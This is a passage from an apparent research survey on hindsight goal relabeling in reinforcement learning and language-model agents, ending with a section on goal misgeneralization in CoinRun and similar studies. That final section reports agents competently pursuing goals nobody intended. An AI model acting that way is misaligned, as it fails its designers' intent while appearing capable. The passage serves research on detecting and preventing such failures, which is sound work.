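On Craftax-Classic, 28 of the 136 goals ended with success rates that rounded to 0%. One was to hold a piece of iron, which requires using a stone pickaxe on a block of iron. The agent made the pickaxe in 91% of attempts and stood next to iron in at least 95%, so mastering the steps toward a goal was evidently not enough for the agent to achieve it.

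### What all-goals updates can't supply

LEO updates every goal after every transition, so it keeps the failures that HER's relabeling drops. Like Kaelbling's update, it should therefore have no hindsight bias. The Craftax results don't test this, because LEO and HER differ in how much they learn from each transition as well as in which goals they use.

A goal that the agent never achieves still receives only failures, so its whole row goes to 0, as for the sealed cell in the corridor. To avoid commanding such goals, Matthews and colleagues chose only from those the agent had seen at least once. When they dropped this rule, every method did much worse on the full game, although LEO's lead over the others grew. So all-goals learning makes an agent less dependent on good commands, but the agent still has to come across a goal before it can learn to reach it.

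When Matthews and colleagues varied the number of goals used in training, the agent's success rate for making a stone pickaxe was higher with more goals. They suggest that pursuing other goals helps because an agent sent to fetch wood and stone ends up with the materials for a pickaxe.

LEO requires a finite list of goals and a reward function that can check each of them. It also gives up some generalization because it treats goals as separate, unrelated entries. The agent can't attempt a goal that isn't on the list, whereas HER's network could accept any of the 10¹⁵ strings in the bit-flipping problem. For mazes with continuous positions, Matthews and colleagues placed a grid of goals over the floor and rounded each target to the nearest grid point. LEO did better than the alternatives in a small maze and about as well as the best of them in a larger one, but Matthews and colleagues expect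 the grid to become impractical when goals have many dimensions.

### One state as proof of many goals

The methods above keep the definition of success fixed. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) question that definition in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*. OGBench commonly uses the full state as the goal, so a robot that has to place a cube also has to match the recorded angles of its own joints. The robot may have put the cube in the right place many times, but the goal still counts as unreached if the robot never reproduced the exact full state.

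Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, gives the agent a second input called a query, a list of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates of the state matter. If n coordinates are active, a state s′ satisfies reference state g under query q when

(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. Suppose the state consists of a cube's position, the cube's angle and the robot's elbow angle, and an episode ends at (30, 90, 45). Full-state relabeling counts this as a success for that triple only. With queries, it also proves that the robot can put the cube at position 30, or turn it to 90 degrees with the elbow anywhere. Three coordinates allow seven non-empty queries, and D coordinates allow 2ᴰ − 1.

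During training, the method takes a reference state from the underlying algorithm's usual relabeling rule and draws a query at random. The default version activates all coordinates, a random selection of them or a contiguous block, so nobody has to explain what the coordinates mean. Vélez García and colleagues added the method to five offline learners. Four also appeared in the OGBench comparison above, and the fifth, GCDL, learns the number of steps to the goal. They compared the method with full-state goals and with goals containing only the coordinates the official task requires, which a designer must specify in advance.

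The table averages their success rates in percent over five manipulation tasks, and gives the single ant maze separately.

| Learner | Manipulation: full state | Goal sets | Task coordinates | Ant maze: full state | Goal sets | Task coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCDL | 24 | 71 | 55 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| GCIVL | 44 | 76 | 82 | 82 | 54 | 91 |
| GCIQL | 32 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| CRL | 11 | 34 | 47 | 21 | 28 | 94 |
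| GCBC | 11 | 39 | 45 | 18 | 44 | 54 |

Across all the manipulation results, goal sets raised the average from 24.5% to 55.0%, close to the 60.6% for task coordinates. In two point mazes, where the state is just the agent's position and has no irrelevant coordinates, the average hardly changed (47.2% and 47.5%). This supports the explanation that full-state goals fail because they include irrelevant coordinates.

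The ant maze fits less well. The state includes the positions and speeds of the ant's legs, which are irrelevant to the task, and using only the task coordinates helped every learner. But goal sets made GCIVL and GCIQL much worse. Vélez García and colleagues warn that many queries may interfere with one another during training, which could explain this result.

One network can answer different queries without retraining. On a one-cube task, it kept its perfect score for the cube's position and did much better than full-state training when the goal was a cube in the air or a position of the robot's hand. It still had difficulty matching the cube's position and orientation together. A query can specify any combination of coordinates, but the data may contain few examples of that combination.

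The method assumes that the state is a list of separate, meaningful coordinates, which camera images do not provide. It also has hindsight bias when the reference state comes from later in the same episode, because the goal is still picked after the outcome, even if the query is random. The method adds no new states to the data, so it can't provide a successful example for a target in the air if the box never left the table.

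## Relabeled instructions in robot and language-model agents

People usually give robots and software agents their goals in words. An instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl" has no coordinates to compare with the final state, so no simple function φ maps a state to the instruction it satisfies. Researchers therefore use a second model to describe what the agent did in a failed episode, and the description becomes the episode's new instruction.

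In HER, a program computes the replacement goal from the state, so the agent has always achieved it, but a model's description of what the agent did can be wrong. When goals come from such descriptions, the goal support consists of the agent's achievements as the descriptions word them, plus anything the descriptions include by mistake. An achievement that never appears in a description stays outside the support, however often it happens.

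Wrong descriptions matter most for goals the agent has never achieved. Suppose a robot has never closed a microwave, but the describing model writes "close the microwave" for 30 of 3,000 failed episodes. If its other descriptions are correct, 99% of the labels are right, but every example of closing the microwave is wrong.

### Instructions written by a script

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought relabeling to language models with a method called Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR). The goal is the instruction, the state is the question and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). After the model answers a batch of questions, a script checks each answer and writes an instruction that the answer satisfies. The model then learns to give the same answers in response to the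 new instructions, so wrong answers also provide training data.

HIR adds a loss that discourages the model from giving the same answer whatever the instruction. Let Pᵢₖ be the log-probability of answer i given the question and instruction of example k. For n examples, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(Pᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Pᵢₖ) ].

It falls when each answer is likely under its own question and instruction and unlikely under the others. On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR outperformed PPO by 11.2% on average and a method that imitates only correct answers by 32.6%.

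The script can check answers reliably because the correct ones are known. But a robot or web agent can do many things that nobody listed in advance, so its episodes need a more flexible description.

### Relabeling a robot's failures

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* trains vision-language-action (VLA) policies for robots. It builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same instruction and compares their rewards. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

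Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

The paper's method, LfH, picks one failed attempt and gives its video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes a short instruction that matches what the robot did, or reports that nothing of interest happened. It then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the outcome is unclear. If the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl and three of the eight attempts did that, those three get advantages of about 1.3 and the other five about −0.8.

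In one test, the starting policy never succeeded at the instruction "close the microwave". GRPO's success rate stayed at zero, while LfH reached 60% by training step 60 and later 94%. The relabeled instructions included putting a mug in the microwave and pulling its door open. When the researchers shuffled these instructions among groups but kept the same episodes and rewards, success fell from 94% to 0%. The policy therefore needed instructions that matched its behavior, and extra variation in the rewards was not enough.

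On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks whose instructions differ from those in the demonstrations, LfH needed about 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached after about 30. On a physical robot arm, the starting policy never put the green container in the bowl and often grasped a roll of tape instead. After 160 attempts, LfH succeeded 56% of the time and GRPO 22%. Each method was trained only once on the physical robot, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

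The safeguards against bad descriptions contributed to these results, since LfH gained less when the researchers removed the object list, the option to report nothing, or the option to be unsure. Some errors still get through. In one example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the new instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

After 20 training steps on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, an adapted version of HIR succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. The adapted HIR imitated every relabeled attempt, whereas LfH compared attempts with one another and kept training on the original instruction. Whether relabeling helps evidently depends on how the agent learns from the new labels.

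### Describing a whole route

Navigation instructions describe a route as well as a destination. During training, an agent often strays from that route, and the instruction no longer matches what the agent sees. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction for the path the agent took. The model also receives one human-written instruction with its route, as an example of the style. The agent then learns to imitate its own actions, given the new instruction.

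Imitating a detour is less harmful here than in GCSL, because the instruction can describe the detour. But if the instruction leaves it out, the agent learns to take a detour that nobody asked for.

The training loss is L_expert + λ · L_hindsight. L_expert trains the agent to take the correct actions for the original instruction, and L_hindsight trains it to imitate its own path under the new instruction. The weight λ measures how well the new instruction, especially the landmarks it names, matches the images along the path. This is an imperfect test of accuracy. In one example, an accurate instruction scored lower because its landmarks looked small in the images.

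Kim and colleagues added their method to ETPNav, an existing navigation agent, and tested it on R2R-CE, a set of English route instructions in simulated buildings. In buildings absent from training, the success rate rose from 57.2% to 62.6%. It rose only to 58.6% when λ was fixed at 1, and only to 58.1% when the describing model had 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. On RxR-CE, where instructions average about 120 words, the method added only about one percentage point, probably because long routes are harder to describe accurately.

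The method surpassed ETPNav's best result with 90% of the human demonstrations, so it reduced the need for them only slightly.

### Web and tool agents

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabeling to language-model agents that use websites and software tools. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the price limit. It fails the original task, but its search is a good demonstration of how to compare suppliers.

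AgentHER first discards episodes with serious reasoning errors. One language model then lists what the agent achieved, writes a new instruction, and rates it, and a different model checks it. If no instruction passes both checks, the pipeline can still keep one that the first model rated slightly below the threshold. An agent then trains on the relabeled episodes and ordinary successes.

In the WebArena experiments, Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 web tasks and tested the trained agents on 200 others. AgentHER raised the success rates of four models by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, AgentHER had a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 22.4% for the best competing method, which extracts reusable workflows from successful episodes. The table shows the results for the same model when Ding changed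 parts of the pipeline.

| Training data | Success rate | Relabeled instructions judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| One model writes the instruction, no second check | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| No confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| Random instructions | 20.4% | not measured |

False labels reduce the benefit, but even random instructions gave a better result than training on successes alone. Part of AgentHER's gain doesn't depend on correct descriptions, perhaps because the agent gets more practice at operating websites. In the microwave test, by contrast, shuffled instructions reduced the robot policy's success to zero.

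The 2.9% figure comes from human ratings of 137 instructions, about four of which were false. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. The ratings are also pooled across all instructions, so they don't show whether errors are concentrated in rare goals.

Repeating the process helped less each time. After the first round, Ding collected new failures from the improved agent and relabeled those. The success rate went from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. As the agent improved, the share of its failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

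### Relabeling for notes and for credit

Other researchers use hindsight without training a policy on relabeled episodes. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, use it to write notes that an agent can look up later, without changing the agent's weights. After a failure, a language model writes a new task that fits what the agent did, and the agent attempts that task from the beginning. Another model then turns the new attempt into written advice.

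Kirtania and colleagues report that relabeling raised the share of passing episodes in the data from 50% to about 66%. They also report that about half of the failures became passes, but that would give 75%, so the two figures are not quite consistent. An episode that passes a new task also yields a note with a method to follow, instead of the warning that a similar failed episode would yield.

The notes helped more with relabeling than without it in all four test settings, which covered computer use, customer service and spreadsheets. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points, with the largest on OSWorld, a set of computer-use tasks, where success rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. But relabeling there also gave the agent about ten extra attempts on top of the original 20, and the comparison doesn't show whether ten more ordinary tasks would have helped as much.

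*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) keeps the original task and uses hindsight to decide which actions in an episode deserve credit. After the episode, it adds the final observation to the prompt and scores how likely each past action is under the model, with and without that observation. It divides the score with the observation by the score without it, then divides this ratio by the episode's average ratio to get the action's weight. In an episode with two actions, if one score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other stays at 0.5, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the weights are about 1.33 and 0.67.

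RELACE multiplies the discounted final reward by this weight. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it succeeded on 96.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 79.4% in WebShop, a simulated store. Those results are 5.5 and 5.6 percentage points above GiGPO, a similar method without hindsight, although the GiGPO scores come from an earlier paper. The results don't measure the effect of replacement goals, because RELACE doesn't create any.

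### Instructions that no episode had fulfilled

A test sentence that is new to an agent may still describe a goal it reached in training under different wording. Pretrained models make this harder to check, because a robot policy may have learned from demonstrations of closing doors before reinforcement learning began.

The starting policy never achieved the microwave and green-container tasks. However, training continued after the first successes, so the final success rates don't measure performance on instructions the policy had never fulfilled. LfH did reach a first success on the microwave task, and GRPO never did. The relabeled instructions may have taught the policy about microwaves and doors, or they may have kept its behavior varied enough to close the door by accident. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

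Training on "put the mug inside the microwave" did not have the harmful side effect of teaching the policy to reach for the mug regardless of the instruction. When the instruction was "close the microwave", the policy's attempts to handle the mug fell to 0% as its success at the task rose.

In a more direct test, policies trained on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks attempted eight instructions from another group, with unseen tasks and scenes. LfH did better on five instructions, tied on two and worse on one. This is weak evidence that LfH is better, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

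The navigation and web studies tested far more new instructions. The navigation test used new buildings, but routes through them still consisted of familiar turns and landmarks. On WebArena, the test tasks differed from those the agents had attempted in training. A relabeled instruction could still match a test task, because the describing model can write any instruction that fits an episode.

Ding also sorted tasks into 18 types. Relabeled instructions covered 14 of them, and the original successes covered 11. Success rates on the four types without relabeled instructions would be a useful test of generalization, but the main results don't report them separately. None of the main experiments in these studies includes a check that a test instruction describes something no training episode had done.

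### Failures and chance outcomes

All six methods keep some information about the original failure.

| Method | How the method uses a failure at the original task |
|---|---|
| HIR | Makes the answer less likely under the other instructions in the batch |
| LfH | Gives the attempt a reward of 0 for the original instruction |
| Route descriptions | Teach the correct actions for the original instruction |
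| AgentHER | Trains the agent to prefer the new pairing of instruction and episode to the original one |
| BREW | Turns the failure into a warning |
| RELACE | Leaves the reward at 0 |

Only the AgentHER experiments measure how much keeping failures helps. Without the preference training, success on WebArena fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. That change also removed a stage of training, so the difference may not come entirely from keeping failures. In LfH, a failure at the original instruction affects the policy only if another attempt in the group earned a different reward.

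None of the main experiments in these studies varied how much outcomes depended on chance. The LfH paper varied the random noise in the policy's actions and found that a moderate amount worked best, but this noise changes what the robot tries, not whether the same action can have different results.

Chance affects some of these tasks. ToolBench, the other benchmark Ding used, relies on remote services that don't always respond, and tool errors account for 25.4% of the collected failures. The rule-based version of AgentHER discards every episode it classifies as a tool error. If an agent can choose between a reliable service and an unreliable one, the training data will leave out many of the unreliable service's failures, much as HER leaves out failed gambles.

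LfH should have less hindsight bias than HER because it scores the whole group against the new instruction. Suppose all eight attempts take the random jump to one of 100 states from the earlier example, and one attempt's result becomes the instruction. That attempt counts as a success, and each of the other seven has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the jump appears to succeed about 13% of the time. In HER's relabeled examples, it appears to succeed every time.

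RELACE would keep the correct average in the two-route example. A failed gamble earns 0, and a successful one gets a weight of 1, because the episode has only one step and that step's ratio equals the average. The gamble's average return is therefore 0.5.

BREW avoids the bias differently, by fixing the new task and then running the agent again. A lucky result in the first episode therefore doesn't guarantee success in the second. If the agent fails, BREW records the failure in the notes. Every relabeled failure requires an extra episode, which is easy to run for a program that edits spreadsheets but harder for a physical robot.

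## Explicit goals as a safeguard against goal misgeneralization

An agent that fails at an unfamiliar task may still skillfully pursue a goal nobody intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the feedback during training was correct. One possible safeguard is to make the goal an input and vary it throughout training, so that the agent has to use it. Hindsight relabeling can supply this variety without new experience, but only with goals the agent has already achieved.

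### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training, going right earned it just as well as going for the coin.

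Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

An agent's value estimates don't reliably show what it is pursuing either. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, their agents ran through it in all 114 cases, although the value network gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall. HER with DDPG also trains separate networks for values and actions, so an agent's actions could diverge from its value estimates there too.

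More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in what such agents pursue. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to find one object, such as a red cross, or one object and then another. They then placed two objects in each maze, sometimes with new shapes or colors, and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents had never had to choose between objects before, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than color, and agents still favored features of their first object after training on the second. None of the agents received a goal as a separate input.

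### Which failures count

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its path looks more like pursuing some goal than following a fixed rule with no goal. They tested this definition on a small grid. A policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting position changed.

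Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if it could learn to do so with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. In one example, an agent learns to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knows the order. When the partner uses a wrong order, the agent still follows it and collects penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. When the experimenters instead flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck, which is only a loss of capability.

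By either definition, a robot arm has misgeneralized its goal if it carries a box to a familiar shelf instead of the new one it was told to use, provided it could have reached the new one. Both definitions exclude an arm that waves about beside the box. They can disagree about an arm that has never lifted anything and pushes the box to the spot below a target in the air. Its behavior is goal-directed and earns no reward, so it meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability unless the arm could quickly learn to lift. Many unreached goals raise this question, because the agent often lacks the ability to achieve them.

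An agent that gambles because of hindsight bias has the right goal but overestimates its chance of reaching it. With correct estimates, it would take the safe route to the same goal, though someone who watched it fall into the trap half the time might suspect that its goal was wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar distinction for agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. Improving the model would probably make an incompetent agent more capable, but it could make an agent with a wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

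Planners that chase impossible targets are harder to classify. In the thesis on rejecting such targets, Zhao argues that better estimates of what is feasible reduce both capability failures and goal failures. Judging a target takes capability, because the agent must know whether and how it can reach the target, and an agent that judges well is less likely to adopt a bad one. This argument treats a planner's intermediate targets as goals. But a planner that heads for an imaginary cell on its way to the treasure still has the treasure as its final goal, and it can't competently reach a cell that doesn't exist. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this failure too is usually a wrong estimate rather than goal misgeneralization. Zhao also presents the distinction between capability and goal failures as one about goal-conditioned agents, although the CoinRun agents had no goal input.

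### Why varying the goal should help

The CoinRun agents could see the coin on the screen, but using its position brought no advantage in training. Supplying that position as a separate input would not have changed this if the coin had stayed at the far right. For an explicit goal to help, it also has to vary in ways that call for different actions.

Suppose an agent moves along an open corridor of ten cells, with its start and goal drawn at random from different cells. If it always moves right, it reaches the goal half the time. If it sweeps the whole corridor, it always reaches the goal, but often late, so it earns less discounted reward. Only an agent that reads the goal can take the shortest route every time, so training favors reading the goal over any fixed habit.

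Experiments in CoinRun support the part of this argument about variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably during testing. Shah and colleagues also prevented the failure in CoinRun by using more diverse training levels.

But an agent can keep a wrong goal despite some contrary evidence. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalized them when monsters caught them. Shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. They had been rewarded for collecting apples in training, but preferring shields had worked well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

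### What relabeling leaves ambiguous

With relabeling, an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun can arise within the goal itself. Suppose an arm has pushed a box all over a table but never lifted it. Each goal has three coordinates, two for the position on the table and one for the height. The height is the same in every goal the arm has achieved, so "move the box to the target" and "move the box to the point on the table below the target" fit every success equally well. If the designer commands a target in the air, the arm may follow the first two coordinates and ignore the third.

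HER also trains on commanded goals, which may include targets in the air, but the arm's attempts at those targets all fail. Training on these failures may therefore make the arm more likely to flounder than to pursue a familiar goal.

The closest evidence for this objection comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to find cheese in a maze. During training, they varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Enlarging the region improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This suggests that an agent trained on a limited set of goals can keep pursuing that set even when the goal lies outside it. However, these agents saw the cheese in an image instead of receiving its position as an input, and they trained without relabeling.

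### Whether the agent has to read the goal

Relabeling pairs the same situation with different goals. If a CoinRun agent stopped on a platform, that platform could become the goal for the episode. The same screen could then appear in training with a platform, a ledge or the coin as the goal, so always running right would no longer be correct.

For this to work, the agent's behavior must also vary. If it only runs to the right, a policy that ignores the goal fits the relabeled data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues warn that learning only from relabeled successes can reinforce an agent's early habits. HER should make this less likely because it takes some random actions and keeps the commanded goals alongside the relabeled ones.

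Even when behavior is varied, knowing the goal may help little in predicting the next action. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) measures this with the mutual information I(A; G | S), which is how much learning the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A, on average, when the state S is already known. The paper proves that if the recorded agent chose its actions from the current state alone, this quantity can't increase as relabeled goals move further into the future.

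For example, suppose a robot places three blocks, and the recorded episodes contain all six orders equally often. If the goal is the arrangement after one block, it shows which block the robot picked first, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. If the goal is the arrangement after two blocks, either of them could have been first, so the goal gives only 0.58 bits about the first pick. The final arrangement is the same for every order, so it gives no information about the first pick.

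Zhou and colleagues also bound how strongly a policy can depend on its goal. For a policy that imitates relabeled actions and gives more weight to those with high Q-values,

E[D²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8α²) + I(A; G | S).

D is the total variation distance between the policy for a goal and the average behavior in the data, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. A larger α makes the policy less responsive to those values. A pure imitator has only the last term. The Q-values help less as the goal gets further away. In a long corridor with γ = 0.9, the gap in Q-value between moving toward the goal and moving away is 0.19 at a distance of one step and about 0.03 at 20 steps.

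To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained policies on recorded data from simulated manipulation tasks. During the test, a planner with perfect information supplied subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. Policies trained only by imitation did much worse when their training goals had been more distant, even though the test subgoals were no further away. Methods that also used value estimates declined less, although in both groups the actions became less sensitive to the goal as training goals became more distant. HER's future rule samples goals evenly from the rest of the episode, which was the most distant of the main distributions they tried. But HER may lose less performance because it uses value estimates and keeps collecting new data.

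Using unrelated states as goals hurt every method. Zhao and colleagues add such goals to help a network recognize impossible targets, but adding them to a policy's imitation data could teach the policy to ignore its goal.

### Nearby goals and new ones

Networks can generalize to unreached goals, as they did with the 50-bit strings. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a network may interpolate to nearby unseen goals, but its performance can fail abruptly outside the trained region. Interpolation can help an agent reach a new shelf between two familiar ones, but it is less likely to help with a target in the air if every goal achieved in training was on the table.

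Exploration can add a goal the agent never achieved to the training data, so that the agent no longer depends on generalization to reach it. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a planner that used a learned model in a maze with four rooms. Each episode ended when the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started there. The model's predictions were accurate for other states, but it misplaced an agent standing on the goal by 10.5 cells, and the planner never succeeded. When the researchers let the agent that collected the data walk through the goal, the planner's success rate rose to 100%. The planner had first failed because it lacked the capability to reach the goal, since none of the routes it simulated could end there.

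Some goals will probably remain unreached however much an agent explores. A designer may not want a robot to practice every emergency, and people can always think of new instructions. For those goals, the safeguard still depends on generalization.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to directly test relabeling-trained agents for goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) comes close, using a simple environment where an explicit input can specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no clear reason. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues, as if they were a hidden goal input. Agents may therefore still misgeneralize if the explicit input can't specify every goal they might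 pursue.

A direct test would have to measure more than success at the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well agents do at a suspected wrong goal that played no part in training. In one maze, agents need keys to open chests but can reach at most three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys probably values collecting them too much.

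For an agent trained with relabeling, the suspected wrong goals would be those it achieved in training that resemble the commanded one. Researchers could exclude some achievable goals from training, command them in the test and record where the agent ends up. If it reliably goes to a familiar goal instead, but can reach the commanded one after a little extra training, the failure meets both definitions. Researchers could then run the same test on a second agent, trained only on commanded goals until it is equally good at the familiar ones, to see whether relabeling makes the failure more or less common.
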